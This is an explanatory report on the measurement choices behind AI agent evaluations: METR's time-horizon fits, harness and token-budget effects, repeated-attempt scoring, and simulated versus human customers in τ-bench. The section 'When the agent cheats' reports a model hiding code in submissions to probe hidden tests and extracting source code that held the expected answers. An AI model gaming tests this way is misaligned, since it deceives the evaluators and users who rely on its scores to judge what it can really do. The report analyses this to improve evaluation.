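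| Required success rate | Task length on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds |

METR does not report the last two values, which come from extending the curve and are not reliable. The curve has only two parameters, so results on long tasks affect its estimates for short ones, and vice versa. METR warns that an agent's 80% horizon can fall because the agent got better at harder tasks. It also tried changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which removed a few odd failures. Although this performance is strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve could now be steeper. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, and the same formula would put the 95% horizon at more than 20 minutes instead of 5.

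The higher the required success rate, the more it matters whether such failures come from the agent or from faulty tasks. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Even 300 passes in a row would only just show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. If 2% of the tasks at every length were impossible, no agent could reach 99% at any length, so every agent's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

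### How much the analysis moves the result

METR's March 2026 analysis followed the discovery that a penalty on steep slopes in its fitting procedure had made the curves too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried other analysis choices that it considered equally reasonable, and reported most of them for Opus 4.6, the model nearest the top of the suite.

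| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes changed to passes | about 9 h | over 2 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

The drop on private tasks comes from just a few tasks. About 15% of the suite is public, including five demanding research-engineering tasks from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 passed four of these nearly every time, whereas its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had passed them half the time or less. METR's simple checks for contamination, a problem on SWE-bench Verified, found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic also told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that the model is simply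 good at this kind of optimisation work, and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

The adjustment for noise corrects for errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded lengths are probably shorter than recorded, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. This lengthens the 50% horizons of the strongest models. To correct for it, METR added more noise, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to a noise-free value. It considers the result very uncertain, because adding noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

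Most of METR's alternative analyses shorten the 50% horizon for recent models, and many lengthen the 80% horizon, so the published gap between the two is probably too wide. For Opus 4.6, adjusting for noise reduces the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon from about 10 to about 6. The headline 50% figure is therefore probably too high, and the standard 80% figure may slightly understate the length of tasks that models can complete dependably.

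METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of this. In January 2026, it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the models' time horizons (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320 and GPT-5 from 138 to 214, while a 2023 version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimated doubling time of the best horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Apart from small effects from a change in infrastructure, these shifts came from the tasks and from chance, not from changes in the models.

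Evidence is most limited for the longest tasks. The enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. None is longer than 30 hours. By February, METR (2026) was calling the suite nearly saturated. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. METR has not released horizons for several well-known models, and says its list is not a complete record of the most capable ones.

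### When the agent cheats

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and got three very different horizons from the same attempts. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on its standard harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment, or uses a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

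| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This suits someone who wants to know how often the agent will do the work as asked. If the returns agent closed a case by editing the record that the shop uses to check refunds, the shop would call that a failure.

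The rule works less well as a measure of ability. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure probably understates what the agent could have done, since it might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Excluding these attempts could overstate its ability, since an agent may cheat mostly on tasks that it can't solve. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. If the first method understates the agent's honest horizon and the second overstates it, the true value is between 11 and 71 hours, but the intervals are so wide that the estimate is still very uncertain. Counting cheating as success mixes the ability to do software work with the ability to find holes in a test.

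METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-run trend, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It adds that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so an evaluator could shift the horizon just by rewriting the instructions. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

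### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the agent has to work out. Its publisher, the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses in September 2026. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score on the semi-private games was 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under the other. The scores compare the agent's number of actions with a human baseline, so 62.7% is not simply the share of games it solved.

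The harnesses differ in what information the model retains. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses a long history (called compaction) instead of dropping the oldest part.

OpenAI had already made the case for these features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model had a record of its moves but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3%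 to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI argues that a test should use these settings because its products do. The company benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's later test of Astra on non-public games also found a large effect.

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness allows a fair comparison because every developer's model uses the same minimal interface, and that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. Another reason for using it is that a harness may contain human problem-solving. The Decoder reported an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This is a good argument against harnesses with built-in strategies for particular games, but a weaker one against the Provider Adapter, whose features are general ways of managing memory.

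Both scores can be right, because changing the harness changes the agent. The 99.9% is more relevant to a customer who will use Astra with its memory features on, but the 62.7% is the right figure to compare with other models' results on the Standard harness. Mixing the two is a common mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that press coverage, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

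The harness also changed how much reasoning effort mattered. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% under the Provider Adapter but ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% under the Standard harness. The lowest Standard score came at low effort, while switching reasoning off gave 35.2%. An evaluator who had only the Standard results might conclude that Astra needs a lot of reasoning to play these games. ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run rather than an average, so small differences between settings mean little.

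Other changes of harness have had much smaller effects. When METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks under both. In paired comparisons, two of the five, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better under Vivaria. The horizon for o3 was 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a longer horizon under Inspect, at 164 minutes compared with 122, but both estimates have wide intervals.

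Differences between harnesses often go unnoticed because few evaluators deliberately vary the harness. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, built a common system for testing agents and ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They found that only two of the nine benchmarks had previously been run with the same harness for four or more of the model set-ups they tested. A difference between two published scores could therefore come from the models, the harnesses or both.

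Harnesses can also leak answers or prevent agents from completing tasks. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard one harness for τ-bench's airline tasks because it leaked test data. Princeton researchers, including some of the same people, later found more faults in a general-purpose harness while preparing the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. On GAIA, a set of questions that need web searches and reasoning, the harness gave agents access to a folder containing the correct answers. File paths revealed the benchmark's name, and agents could visit websites that hosted the answers. The same harness lacked a component for opening spreadsheets, so agents failed every task that came with one. These faults would change scores, some upward and some downward, even with the same tasks and grader.

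### Token and time budgets

Most evaluators stop an agent after a set number of tokens, steps or hours, mainly to control costs. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied the effect of raising this limit. It gave agents up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at its private cybersecurity tasks. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

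A fixed token budget affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve a task with the time a skilled person would need, across 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The two rise together, though with a lot of scatter. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, an agent will often run out partway through tasks that take a person a few hours. The grader then records failures that more tokens might have turned into successes, which makes the fitted curve drop too early.

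AISI estimated that the 80% horizon of frontier models on these cybersecurity tasks was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. Testing at the lower budget therefore underestimated both current ability and recent progress.

AISI still uses the 2.5-million cap for some of its tracking because, without it, agents succeed so often on the existing tasks that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Using the same cap for every model also makes comparisons possible. This is a sensible way to rank models when the tasks have become too easy, but the resulting horizon depends partly on the cap and shouldn't be used to estimate what an attacker with more money could do. The capped result may be the right one for other purposes. For example,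 a shop that gives its returns agent a small budget per customer wants to know how the agent performs within that budget.

Larger token budgets help only on some tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, found substantial gains in cybersecurity, mathematics and command-line work, among others. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. The paper recommends that evaluators publish a curve of success against budget and compare models at the same budget.

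Higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of Kapoor and colleagues' runs, but they varied how much a model thinks, while AISI varied how long the whole attempt could continue. Kapoor and colleagues' "high" reasoning setting for Anthropic's models was only 4,096 tokens, compared with AISI's millions, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Both findings can hold, because an agent may gain from more chances to try things and correct its mistakes without gaining from longer thought before each step.

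Test designers who set a time limit in hours must also decide what to grade when time runs out. In *InferenceBench* (2026), agents had two hours to make a language model run as fast as possible on one graphics processor. The score was based on the server running at the end, and an agent that left a broken or disqualified server got the same score as an unimproved system. Only 117 of 180 runs passed the checks. Some agents had measured a good configuration partway through and then left a broken server. Partly for this reason, the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with an average speed-up of 8.08 times, while Claude Opus 4.7 came thirteenth out of 15 with 2.25. Grading the final server measures whether an agent can keep a good solution, which is what a customer would care about, as well as whether it can find one, while grading the best server from the two hours would measure only the latter.

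Extra hours might not have helped these agents much, because they typically tried only one set of non-default options for the most popular serving software and spent the rest of the time re-measuring, repairing or fine-tuning. A simple automated search through the available options reached 11.53 times in the same two hours.

Evaluators can also use cost to choose a budget. Irregular, the security company that partnered with AISI on the March study, proposes cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs $10 and one in five succeeds, each success costs $50. Cost per success is high with very small budgets because few attempts succeed, and it rises again with very large ones because attempts that will never succeed run longer. An evaluator who wants to know what the agent can do economically could reasonably choose the budget where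 cost per success is lowest. That budget can still miss rare, expensive successes, which may be the ones that matter for security. Agents with equal scores can also differ in cost. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found that o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much.

### One success in several attempts, or success every time

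Evaluators can also spend a budget on several separate attempts, and then they need a rule for combining the results. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, often written pass@k, is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance that all k succeed, written pass^k, is

p^k

An agent that has an 80% chance of success on each independent attempt scores 99.8% if it must succeed at least once in four attempts, but 41% if it must succeed in all four.

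These formulas work for a single task, but applying them to an average over many tasks can give badly wrong answers, because some tasks are much harder for the agent than others. Suppose an agent behaves as GPT-5 did on tasks of around two hours, always completing a third of them and never completing another third, and suppose it succeeds half the time on the rest. Its average success rate is 50%. If every task had a 50% chance of success, the agent would succeed at least once in four attempts on 94% of tasks, and in all four on 6%. With this mix of tasks, the figures are 65% and 35%. An evaluator who wants either figure has to run each task several times and count the successes.

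The at-least-one rule makes sense when someone can recognise the successful attempt, or when only one success is needed. A programmer with a good set of tests can run an agent four times and keep the patch that passes. An attacker needs to break into a network only once. But the returns agent deals with each customer once, so the shop can't choose the best of four attempts. The shop's owner would learn more from the stricter rule, or from the success rate for each type of request.

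*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* let agents submit several answers and, in some runs, told them whether an answer was correct. This feedback is also a running condition. An agent that learns it was wrong and tries again will score higher than one that has to judge its own answers, and few real customers could reliably provide such feedback.

Princeton's tracker, which continues the reliability work by Rabanser and colleagues, measures the gap between the two rules for 15 agents on τ-bench and GAIA. The gap was substantial for every model. Accuracy has risen steadily over two years of releases, but reliability has improved only a little. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than the models they replaced but no more reliable. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the researchers attribute to larger models having more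 ways to approach a task.

Predictable failures also count as consistent. The agent with the highest accuracy in the tracker (80.0%) scored 0.77 for overall consistency, while another with 27.6% accuracy scored 0.76. A shop could not choose between the two agents based on consistency alone.

The scoring formula also matters. The preprint of the Princeton researchers' paper used a formula that gave a task zero for outcome consistency if the runs disagreed at all, a mistake that four outside readers spotted. An agent that passed a task four times out of five got 0, the same as one that passed about half the time. Under the corrected formula, the agent that passed four times out of five gets 0.36.

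The tracker also varies the conditions between attempts. Most agents handled technical faults such as a failing tool well, but several were sensitive to superficial rewording of the instructions. Repeating an identical prompt five times cannot detect this weakness, which is a serious omission when testing an agent whose customers will each word their requests differently.

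## Simulated users compared with real people

Customers reword their requests, forget order numbers, answer half of a question, change their minds and lose patience. Testing an agent with enough real customers to cover all of this is slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer. τ-bench uses simulated users, and two groups of researchers have rerun its tasks with people in the customer's place.

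### How τ-bench simulates a customer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 tasks set in a shop and 50 set in an airline. Each task starts from an instruction that only the simulated user, played by a model, receives. In one, the simulated user is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchanges, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. She is in debt, sad and "very brief". The agent has to find out what she wants by talking to her. It has the shop's policy and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. The simulated user sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. The conversation lasts until the simulated user ends it or the agent has taken 30 actions.

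A program then checks that the final database matches the one outcome that the policy and the customer's wishes allow, and that the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. The agent must pass both checks. For Mei Davis, it must return the bottle, change nothing else, and mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The checks are fast, but they would pass an agent that broke the policy by making the return without asking her to confirm.

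Yao and colleagues wanted each task to have only one right outcome, so they ran it with a GPT-4 Turbo agent, read the conversations, and rewrote the customer's instruction until they found no ambiguity. The simulated customer therefore has an unusually precise aim.

### Putting people in the customer's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, March 2026), 451 people in the United States played the customers in all 165 tasks, with three people attempting each task. The agent, GPT-5.2, then attempted the same tasks with 31 different simulated users. Because the agent, tasks and grader stayed the same, the comparison isolates the effect of the customer.

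The agent succeeded in 63.6% of attempts when real people played the customer. Most general-purpose models produced higher success rates in that role, up to 77.8%. A developer who relied on the model with the highest rate would see a failure rate of 22.2% instead of 36.4% and miss about two-fifths of the failures.

Zhou and colleagues trace the gap to how simulated users behave. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and thanked the agent at the end. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. The same pattern appears across the conversations:

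| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A customer who supplies details early and cooperates after mistakes spares the agent some of the hardest parts of the job, which plausibly explains the higher success rate. However, the researchers did not vary these behaviours one at a time to see which of them raised it.

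The human figure may itself be too high. The researchers used GPT-5 to screen out conversations in which participants had played the role badly or filled in the survey carelessly. People who misread their instructions probably succeeded less often, so removing them probably raised the success rate, even though a real shop has to serve such customers too.

### Measuring a simulator's resemblance to people

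To rank the simulators, Zhou and colleagues built the User-Sim Index (USI), a score out of 100 with six equally weighted parts:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + Eval + 100 × (1 − ECE)) / 6

The four D terms cover communication style, how the customer gives out information, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each averages several measures, and each measure compares a simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

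score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent agree with people's ratings. ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap across levels of task difficulty between the agent's success rate with the simulator and its success rate with people.

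The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku.

Someone estimating a failure boundary should look at the calibration error before the index, because a simulator can sound unlike a person and still produce similar success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest calibration error of the simulators, 0.081, the same as when people were compared with other people. Its index was only 60.3, partly because its communication style was so unlike that of real people. GPT-5.1 had a higher index, 73.5, but also a higher calibration error, 0.172. These results are also evidence against a simple link between politeness or wordiness and inflated success. The researchers recommend reporting the parts of the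 index separately.

### Why simulators trained to imitate people scored lower

Four of the 31 simulators were trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation. The agent succeeded less often with each of them than with real people. These simulators may be more realistic and therefore harder to serve. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for agents, describes earlier work on one of them, UserLM, as showing that more realistic users exposed weaknesses that cooperative simulators had hidden.

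Zhou and colleagues instead blame UserLM's limited ability to follow complex role-playing instructions. UserLM sometimes switched roles and introduced itself as a customer service agent. It also used almost twice as many order numbers and other identifiers per message as people did.

Evidence from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, supports this second explanation. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports a success rate of 61% with people and 22% with UserLM. After excluding failures attributable to the user or the test environment, the rates were 75% and 70%. This implies that such failures made up about 19% of all attempts with people and 69% with UserLM. The low score with UserLM therefore came mostly from faults in the simulated user or the test environment, rather than from the, simulated customer being demanding. The adjustment depends on correctly judging what caused each failure. The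 adjusted rate is also not what a shop would see, because its customers cause failures too.

Large general-purpose models also make mistakes as customers. For *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, researchers tested two candidate simulators with an agent built on GLM-5.2. Simulator errors serious enough to affect the result occurred in 23.9% of conversations when GLM-5.2 played the customer and 50.0% when Qwen3.5 did. These percentages are approximate because another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classified the errors, but they are too large to ignore when interpreting a success rate.

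### When customers disagree with the grader

Zhou and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had completed their task. Participants said it had succeeded in 70.6% of the attempts that the grader failed, and that it had been unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that the grader passed. Given the grader's 63.6% pass rate, the two disagreed on nearly half of all attempts. Their overall success rates differ much less, because participants' answers imply a rate of about 68%.

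These figures are not rates of false passes and false fails, because participants can misjudge attempts too. A participant might well be pleased with a refund that the policy forbids. Some of the 33% may also be correct refusals. The survey let participants answer that the agent had failed because of a policy issue that it clearly explained, and the grader had passed 81% of the attempts with that answer. The grader can also be wrong, because it requires an exact match with the expected database and some of τ-bench's tasks are faulty. A shop that cares about both its policy and its customers would need both the grader's judgment and the customers'.

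A simulated user can't supply the customer's opinion of an agent. When GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey as real people, it rated the agent's human-likeness higher than they did by 55% of the scale and overestimated how willing they would be to use the agent again. It rated task completion slightly lower than they did.

### Errors that vary with the task and the speaker

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had published a similar comparison in January, using GPT-4o as the agent. They first changed only the simulated user and ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each one. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same agent's highest and lowest scores therefore differed by nearly 9 points, a gap that would look like progress between two versions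 of an agent.

The researchers chose 18 retail tasks for the comparison with people, three from each of six levels. GPT-4o, playing both agent and customer, had attempted every retail task five times, and a task's level was its number of successes, from zero to five. They removed names and personality cues from the instructions, then gave each participant four tasks. The participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups.

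Their calibration error is the source of the one in the User-Sim Index. If w is the share of human attempts at a level, and s is the agent's success rate there,

calibration error = Σ w × | s(people) − s(simulator) |

Suppose the returns agent has these success rates, with a third of the human attempts at each level:

| Level | Simulated customers | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
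| Medium | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Hard | 10% | 30% | 20 points |

The calibration error is (10 + 20 + 20) / 3, or 16.7 points. The averages, 53.3% and 50%, differ by only 3.3 points because the simulator is too easy on two levels and too hard on the third. The calibration error includes errors that cancel in an average, but it doesn't show their direction. It also includes random variation, so it would rarely be zero even for a perfect simulator.

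With US participants, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of attempts, and the calibration error was 15.1 points. Success rates with simulated users and with people differed most on two groups of tasks. On tasks the agent had never completed with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks it had completed in three of five simulated runs (60%), it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

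The US average also combines groups with very different results. Success was 50.6% with White participants who mostly used Standard American English and 39.4% with Black participants who mostly used African American Vernacular English. Calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. The difference in success remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Because the groups also differed in race, the results don't show that dialect caused the whole difference.

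The difference was larger among participants aged 55 or over, with success at 52.1% for speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, though the latter group had only 22 people. Among participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria, success ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. If the shop tested with one simulated customer, it would get a single estimate of where the agent fails, but that point may differ among its customers.

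The simulated conversations also failed for different reasons than the ones with real people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones, while the user alone was at fault in 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones. A developer who studied only simulated failures might work on improving the agent's tool calls when customers needed an agent that noticed their mistakes and omissions.

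### Whether the two studies conflict

Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users mostly inflate agents' success rates. Seshadri and colleagues found that they inflate success rates on moderately difficult tasks but understate them on the hardest ones. Part of that understatement probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks.

Five attempts are too few to establish that an agent can't complete a task. If its true success rate with the simulator is 20%, it will still fail all five attempts about a third of the time. The lowest level therefore includes tasks on which the agent was unlucky, and its success rate on these tasks would rise in a second set of simulated runs, even with no people involved, an effect called regression to the mean.

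The size of the effect depends on how true success rates vary across the retail tasks. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a task with k successes in five runs has an expected true rate of

(k + 1) / 7

This gives 14% for the lowest level. The figure is 19% if the spread is similarly wide but averages 68%, the agent's overall success rate with GPT-4o as the customer. Regression to the mean could therefore account for 14 to 19 of the 31 points by which the simulator seemed to underestimate success on the hardest tasks. It can't explain the result for moderate tasks, because their expected rate would be 57% or 62%, still well above the 39% with people.

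The remaining underestimate of 12 to 17 points may be real, perhaps because a simulated user leads the agent into the same mistake every time, while people vary enough that some avoid it. But with only three tasks at each level, one or two unusual tasks could also explain the underestimate.

The mix of tasks also affects the gap between simulated and real users. The 18 tasks were chosen to average 50% success with simulated users, and the agent scored about 5 points lower with US participants. If true success rates average 68% across all the retail tasks, fresh simulated runs on these 18 would average about 55%, and the gap would be closer to 10 points. The full benchmark has a smaller share of hard tasks than this balanced sample, so underestimates on hard tasks would lower its average less. Both studies are therefore compatible with simulated users inflating success rates on average, but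 their effect on the hardest tasks remains uncertain. The studies also used different agents, and GPT-5.2 may react to difficult customers differently from GPT-4o.

Zhou and colleagues' calibration error can't settle the question. They sorted tasks by average success across all the simulators, which luck affects much less, but their total doesn't show the direction of the error at each level. A direct test would rerun the simulator on the 18 tasks and keep the original levels. Seshadri and colleagues reran the tasks with a less polite simulator and sorted them again. Eleven of the 18 changed level, which they take as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt. If true success rates are evenly spread, about 11 tasks would change level by luck with the same prompt.

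### Attempts to fix the simulator

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a new prompt could make GPT-5-mini less polite and forthcoming as a simulated user. On 50 tasks, the prompt asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and displays of emotion became rarer. The calibration error worsened from 0.18 to 0.29, and the User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The researchers describe the experiment as small and do not conclude that prompting can never work.

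Seshadri and colleagues also had mixed results. Their less polite simulator reduced the calibration error for speakers of African American Vernacular English by 4.9 points but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated user a typical name and a city from a particular country reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points but raised it by 8.6 for Kenyan participants. Some of these changes may be noise, since they also sorted the tasks into new levels each time.

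Training simulators on human conversations may work better than prompting them. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports trained simulators that come close to people on some parts of the User-Sim Index. Its larger model scored 92.5 for reactions to errors, compared with 93.5 for people. The gap was wider for communication style, at 62.1 compared with 87.4 for people. Imitating one kind of behaviour well doesn't carry over to the rest, so an evaluator has to check the agent's success rates separately.

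### Customers who can walk away

In both studies, the researchers had asked participants to finish the task, which gave them a reason to continue where a real customer could give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examined this with 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment.

Chen gave a simulator the first part of a real conversation and asked it for the customer's next message. A language model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy. Because both messages followed the same history, differences from earlier turns couldn't build up. The simulated messages were on average 0.09 steps too close to buying for customers who eventually bought, and 0.40 steps too close for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of the sampled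 messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated non-buyers. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest reduced its average bias, but the difference in bias between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed because the simulator now made eventual buyers too reluctant.

The results come from one company and one type of sale. A model did the scoring, although the contrast persisted when Chen used a different model. The results matter most for agents that persuade. Someone returning shoes usually wants the refund but may still abandon a long conversation, which τ-bench's simulated customers are not instructed to do. Paid participants may also under-represent customers who leave, in which case even the 63.6% is optimistic.

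### The case for simulated users

Simulated users are cheap and always available. In Yao and colleagues' original tests, GPT-4 played a retail customer for about 23 cents per task. Evaluators can therefore repeat a task many times or rerun the whole suite after every change to the agent. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task 40 times to check its difficulty. Zhou and colleagues defend simulators for quick, repeatable experiments like these and for broad comparisons between models, and suggest following up with people on a smaller set of tasks.

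When testers don't simulate a user, they often test with no user at all, which can be worse. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared a chatbot answering 396 multiple-choice questions alone with people answering them using the same chatbot. When the chatbot alone had to reply with a single letter, as in many standard tests, its accuracy differed from that of people using it by 21 points on average. Letting it answer in free form reduced the difference to 10 points. Two models that were 25 points apart on their own were less than 10 points apart when people used them. Training a simulated user on some of the human conversations raised the correlation between its results and people's on new questions by more than 0.2. The study tested chatbots answering questions, so its figures don't transfer to agents, but it shows that leaving people out can make a test much less accurate.

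Some simulators also perform fairly well on narrow tasks. *SimulatorArena* (2025) found that ratings from the best simulators had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human judgments of assistants for mathematics tutoring and document writing. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), where agents can ask a simulated user for help, reviewers judged only 4 of 312 simulated replies incorrect. However, they assessed whether a person would respond similarly and did not run the tasks with people. A simulated user that only answers questions can also make fewer kinds of mistakes than one that must pursue a goal through a whole conversation.

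Another defence, from Yao and colleagues, is that a simulator's lapses in reasoning or memory resemble the limitations of real users, and agents should cope with both. This is fair when a simulated customer approves the wrong lamp without checking it, but less persuasive when the model playing the customer starts acting as the service agent, because shops don't need agents that can handle that.

How closely a simulator must match people depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then gave the same tasks to simulated versions of them. The simulated shoppers matched the people well on whether to buy, with an F1 score (a measure of agreement from 0 to 1) of 0.9, but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product. A retailer could use such a simulation to estimate how many shoppers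 will buy something, but not to find out which recommendations will lead a particular customer to the wrong item.

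## Simulated environments compared with live and physical ones

Evaluators can simulate other parts of a test besides the customers. The returns agent also uses an order database, a payment service and a courier's website, and each of these can be real or simulated. If the simulated version gives faster, tidier or more predictable responses than the real one, the agent's chance of success changes. A pass in simulation is therefore evidence about real use only if agents that pass in simulation also tend to succeed in real use.

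### A ladder of environments

The easiest substitute for a tool to set up is a language model that writes the tool's replies. When the agent looks up order 4471, for example, the model makes up a plausible order. Nobody has to build a database, so an evaluator can test the agent with a tool that doesn't exist yet. But the model may describe the same order differently two steps later. ToolEmu (2024) works this way. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that ToolEmu's validation tested whether failures in the emulation could plausibly happen in reality. That doesn't establish whether an agent that passes in the emulation would also pass with the real tool.

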